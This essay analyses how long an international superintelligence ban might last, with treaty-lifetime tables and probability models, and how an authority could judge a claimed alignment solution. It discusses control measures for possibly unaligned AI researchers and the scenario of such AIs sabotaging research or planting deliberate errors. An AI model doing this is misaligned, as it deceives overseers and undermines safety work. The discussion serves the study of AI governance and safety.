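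Alexander's last reason is that other dangers accumulate while people wait for AI that could help prevent them. He mentions nuclear war, engineered pandemics and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). He pictures the risk from AI falling and the other risks rising until they are equal. A better rule is to keep waiting as long as another year of research lowers the risk from AI by more than the other dangers add in that year. If they add 0.1 percentage points a year, a thirty-year wait adds about 3 points, which would be worthwhile if the research lowered the risk from AI by 10 points. Alexander thinks these other dangers allow for waiting decades but not centuries.

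### How long arms-control agreements have lasted

Alexander cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The table adds several other well-known agreements.

| Agreement | In force | Years | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970– | 56 | Still in force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
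| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | 30 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 15 | Expired |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997– | 29 | Still in force; Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 15 | Expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | 2 | The United States withdrew |

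Alexander is roughly right about START. The two treaties together lasted thirty years, with a 14-month gap between them. But verification ended well before the second treaty did. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, although it kept observing the warhead limits, according to CENJOWS (2026), an Indian defence think tank. President Trump then declined a Russian proposal to respect the main limits for another year after the treaty expired, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026).

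The wider record of arms control is no more encouraging. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Almost 40% had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, adds that some strategists came to see treaties such as the INF Treaty as too constraining. Strategists could come to see a successful AI ban the same way once the danger seemed remote.

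The agreements that lasted longest withstood some cheating. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that Iran's illegal nuclear programme came to light in 2002, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was 32 years old. The treaty survived, and one more country with a few bombs would not have destroyed the world, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive even one successful violation.

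These lifetimes can be compared with estimates of how long alignment will take. Suppose the ban has a constant chance of collapsing each year, with a half-life of *B* years, and researchers have a constant chance of solving alignment each year, with a half-life of *R* years. The chance that they finish before the ban collapses is

*B / (B + R)*

The AI Futures Project's estimate implies that a ban would have a half-life of about ten years if the deal begins around 2030. If alignment has a half-life of thirty years, meaning an even chance of being solved within that time, researchers have a 25% chance of solving it before the ban ends. That chance rises to 50% if the ban's half-life is also thirty years. If alignment instead has the 117-year half-life of famous conjectures, the chance is 8% with a ten-year half-life for the ban and 20% with a thirty-year one.

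The formula is too optimistic if alignment needs a minimum number of years of sequential work, because it allows for a lucky solution in the first few years. If the work takes exactly thirty years, a ban with a ten-year half-life has only a 12.5% chance of lasting long enough. The formula may also be too pessimistic, because it treats the first collapse as final, whereas governments replaced START I after it expired. The 50% estimate also covers a deal that only weakens, and it concerns an agreement under which AI keeps advancing, whereas a complete halt might be either more or less stable.

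### Giving the research to AI

Plan A expects time to be limited, so it doesn't rely on people to solve alignment. Under the plan, companies keep training stronger models, up to a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the companies stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and those systems do most of the alignment research.

Because these systems may not be aligned, the plan relies on control, which means keeping an AI from doing harm even if it tries to. The models run in guarded data centres whose outgoing connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander says this wouldn't contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan stops short of building one.

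Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if only humans did the research, "a decade probably wouldn't be enough". He thought that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could plausibly finish in a few years. Their speed matters more than their number, because it shortens steps that have to be done one after another. They could do thirty years of uninterrupted human thinking in less than four months, though their experiments would run no faster. He gave no calculation to support his claim about a decade, and he wasn't asked whether thirty or fifty years of human work would be enough.

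The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related argument in an essay on automating alignment research. Making superintelligence safe could take a huge amount of work, and people are "slow, and scarce". He compares having humans do all the research with having them first build an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the top human experts. He argues that building this AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could do the latter unaided could also build the AI and use it to finish sooner. The AI might also help them succeed where they would fail alone.

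If his premise is right, the AI-assisted path is available whenever the human-only path is, but it could still be more dangerous. People have to build a system capable of sabotaging their research before they know whether it will, and Carlsmith considers such sabotage a very serious way the plan could fail. Kokotajlo accepts about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A. A reader of Zvi's post thinks control would fail much sooner, because millions of brilliant agents would not stay within anyone's political order. Carlsmith prefers the AI-assisted path partly because he doubts that governments could sustain a long global pause, and speed would matter less if a pause were sure to last fifty years.

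### The case for a longer halt

Plan A calls a complete shutdown Plan S. Kokotajlo objects mainly that a shutdown would eventually break down and companies would then race ahead at full speed. One reader of the announcement proposed making the race slow to restart. Governments would destroy many of the existing AI chips, the factories that make them, and the machines that print the most advanced circuits. They would also disperse the engineering teams. The reader expected that if the agreement then failed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years.

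This would improve the odds in the earlier example. If alignment takes thirty years and rebuilding takes ten, the ban has to last only twenty. With a ten-year half-life, it has a 25% chance of lasting that long, compared with 12.5% for the full thirty years. If rebuilding takes twenty years, the chance is 50%. The gain depends on governments continuing to pay for alignment research while their companies race to rebuild.

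Plan A has the opposite weakness. The world keeps adding chips during the deal, so AI could advance much faster if the deal collapsed. *Plan A's Problem with Dry Tinder* compares this to building flammable structures around a fire. Kokotajlo says companies might by then have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when the deal began. The proposed remedy is to make each side able to destroy the other's new data centres, for example by putting American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Governments would have to accept much more than inspections.

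A Plan A co-author replied that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. Under Plan A, the open projects can stay ahead of a hidden one, but if everybody else has stopped, a hidden project with 100,000 chips could slowly improve its algorithms until it had a decisive lead. The reader answered that most chips probably fail after about five years of use, and that spies would probably discover the project. A hidden stock of chips that can't be replaced would shrink over a thirty-year ban, which makes the ten-year estimate less alarming. But if algorithms improved fast enough, the surviving chips could still be enough.

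Supporters of a longer halt also think the world might become a safer place to build AI. The same reader noted that France and Germany are on far better terms than they were in 1926, and hoped that the great powers of 2126 would be equally friendly. But anyone in 1926 who expected closer cooperation over the next twenty years would have been badly wrong.

The two camps are closer than their labels suggest, and they disagree mostly about whether people should use the early years to build stronger AI. Plan A allows its pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment, and Kokotajlo said he might switch to Plan S if it proved more feasible and stable.

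### Recognising a solution

Somebody would also have to decide when the research had succeeded. If people can't safely test a superintelligence by building one, an authority has to approve the method beforehand. MIRI's 2024 strategy update admitted that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to move forward. Enhancing the researchers first would only postpone the problem, since ordinary officials would still have to judge the enhanced researchers' proposals.

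How hard it would be to recognise a solution depends on the kind of research involved. Carlsmith notes that people have a good record of judging work they can check by experiment or formal proof, but a much weaker one with what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting, where they can only think and argue, and disagreements last for generations. He expects getting all the way to a safe superintelligence to require some conceptual research. Experts already disagree about which alignment research is any good.

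Human-only research has an advantage here. Carlsmith observes that colleagues usually have good reason to believe a human researcher is trying to get the right answer, but may lack such evidence about an AI. Examiners would mostly be looking for honest mistakes in human work, but in Plan A's research they would also have to look for deliberate errors made by AI systems as clever as the best examiners.

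In 2025 Wei Dai distinguished between legible and illegible safety problems, which makes the authority's task look harder. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough to hold back an AI until it is solved. They are likely to overlook or fail to understand an illegible problem, so they may go ahead while it is still unsolved. Dai argued that solving legible problems can therefore do harm, because it removes leaders' reasons to wait and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

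Jailbreaks are a legible problem, since anyone can watch a chatbot give bomb-making instructions. It is much harder to see whether an AI reasons well about philosophy. A reader complained that Plan A's superintelligences appear to acquire this ability without anyone working on it. An author agreed that it might be very difficult to achieve and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. If people who spent months on the scenario gave the problem too little attention, a government committee could easily miss it.

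Dai's argument implies that an authority might lift a ban once researchers had solved every problem on its list, even if the list was incomplete. Research on making hidden problems understandable would then be as valuable as research on solving the known ones, even though it would appear to delay the end of the ban.

A long ban also gives the authority many chances to make a mistake. If it approves one in twenty flawed proposals and receives thirty of them over the years, there is a 79% chance that it will approve at least one. With an error rate of one in a hundred, the chance is still 26%. The authority could estimate its error rate by asking researchers to write proposals with subtle, deliberate flaws and mixing them in with the real ones. This would measure how well examiners catch flaws that somebody already knows how to make.

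### A theorem submitted to the authority

Suppose that twenty years into a ban, five theorists submit a theorem about an idealised agent. The agent always takes the action that scores best according to its own beliefs, its goals have a particular mathematical form, and it builds only agents whose goals have the same form. According to the theorem, no decision by such an agent will reduce a stop command's chance of working by more than one in a million. The theorists propose to train a superintelligence of this kind.

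| What the authority has to check | Who could check it | How firm the answer could be |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion follows from the assumptions | Mathematicians using proof-checking software | Nearly certain |
| The formal definition of a working stop command captures what people mean by it | Theorists and philosophers | Open to dispute, since no experiment can settle it |
| The trained system has goals of the required form | Interpretability researchers and experimenters | Weak with present tools |
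| Any agents it builds have such goals too, and faults or intruders can't change them | Security and hardware engineers | Moderate, from tests on weaker systems |
| The permitted risk is small enough, and the staff would give the command in time | Safety engineers and inspectors | Moderate, depending on how people use the system |

The proof is the easiest item to check. Ordinary proof-checking software would be legal even under the strictest ban, and it can confirm each step, but it can't confirm that the theorem is about the right thing. A proof checker would have approved Soares and colleagues' 2015 theorems about utility indifference, which were correct, even though the agent they described would build machinery that ignored the shutdown button.

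The match between the agent and the trained system is probably the weakest point. The language models that Cullen and colleagues trained to be neutral about shutdown fitted the theory only approximately. If the same were true of the new system, the theorem would guarantee nothing about it. The theorists would have to prove a second version showing that small departures from the ideal goals cause only small increases in risk. They would also need a way to measure those departures in a network more capable than any they had studied.

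The examiners would also need to know whether the theorem limits the total risk or only the risk from each decision. If it allowed a one-in-a-million risk of failure per decision, a system that makes a billion decisions a year could fail about a thousand times a year.

Suppose the examiners are 99% confident about the proof, 80% about the definition, 60% about the trained system, 80% about its successors and security, and 90% about its use. If these judgements are independent, they should be about 34% confident in the whole case. Complete certainty about the proof would raise that figure by less than half a percentage point. The authority might reasonably refuse to lift the ban but allow the theorists to train a system slightly stronger than existing ones, to find out whether the goals keep the required form.

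### When the experts disagree

Independent examiners would be hard to find. Few people work on alignment theory, and even if the field grew, many of those qualified to judge the theorem would have worked with its authors or on a rival programme. Suppose 18 outsiders understand it well enough to give an opinion, and 14 accept the case while four think the definition of a working stop command leaves out something important.

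This is more reassuring if the experts reached their views independently. Suppose each expert is right 70% of the time and the authority starts with no opinion. If all 18 judged independently, the odds that the majority is right would be almost 5,000 to 1. But if they belong to three schools whose members think alike, and two schools accept the case, the authority has in effect heard only three opinions, and the chance that the majority is right is 70%. Alignment theorists tend to work within a founder's programme, so 70% is probably closer to the truth.

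The vote also depends on who counts as an expert, which the Statement on Superintelligence does not define. If the authority asked a thousand machine-learning researchers, 95% might approve because the system had passed all its tests, even though few of them had studied the disputed definition. A near-unanimity rule could let four committed sceptics keep the ban in place indefinitely, whether or not they were right, but a two-thirds rule would override them even though they might be the only people who had noticed a fatal mistake.

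The authority could instead ask what the dissenters' objection depends on. If they doubted that the trained system had the right goals, it could ask them to name an experiment that would change their minds, and delay its decision until someone had run it. If they disputed the definition, there might be no such experiment, but they could still help by describing a situation in which the agent satisfies the definition but defeats its purpose, as Soares and colleagues did with the building site. If they found one, the theorists would have to revise their work. If they couldn't find one after several years, some of the majority would take this as evidence that the definition was sound, but the dissenters might reply that a superintelligence would search harder than they had.

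Scientists might never settle such a dispute, and governments would then have to decide. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to lift the ban. A government could cite the fourteen if it expected to gain from superintelligence, or the four if it feared falling behind.
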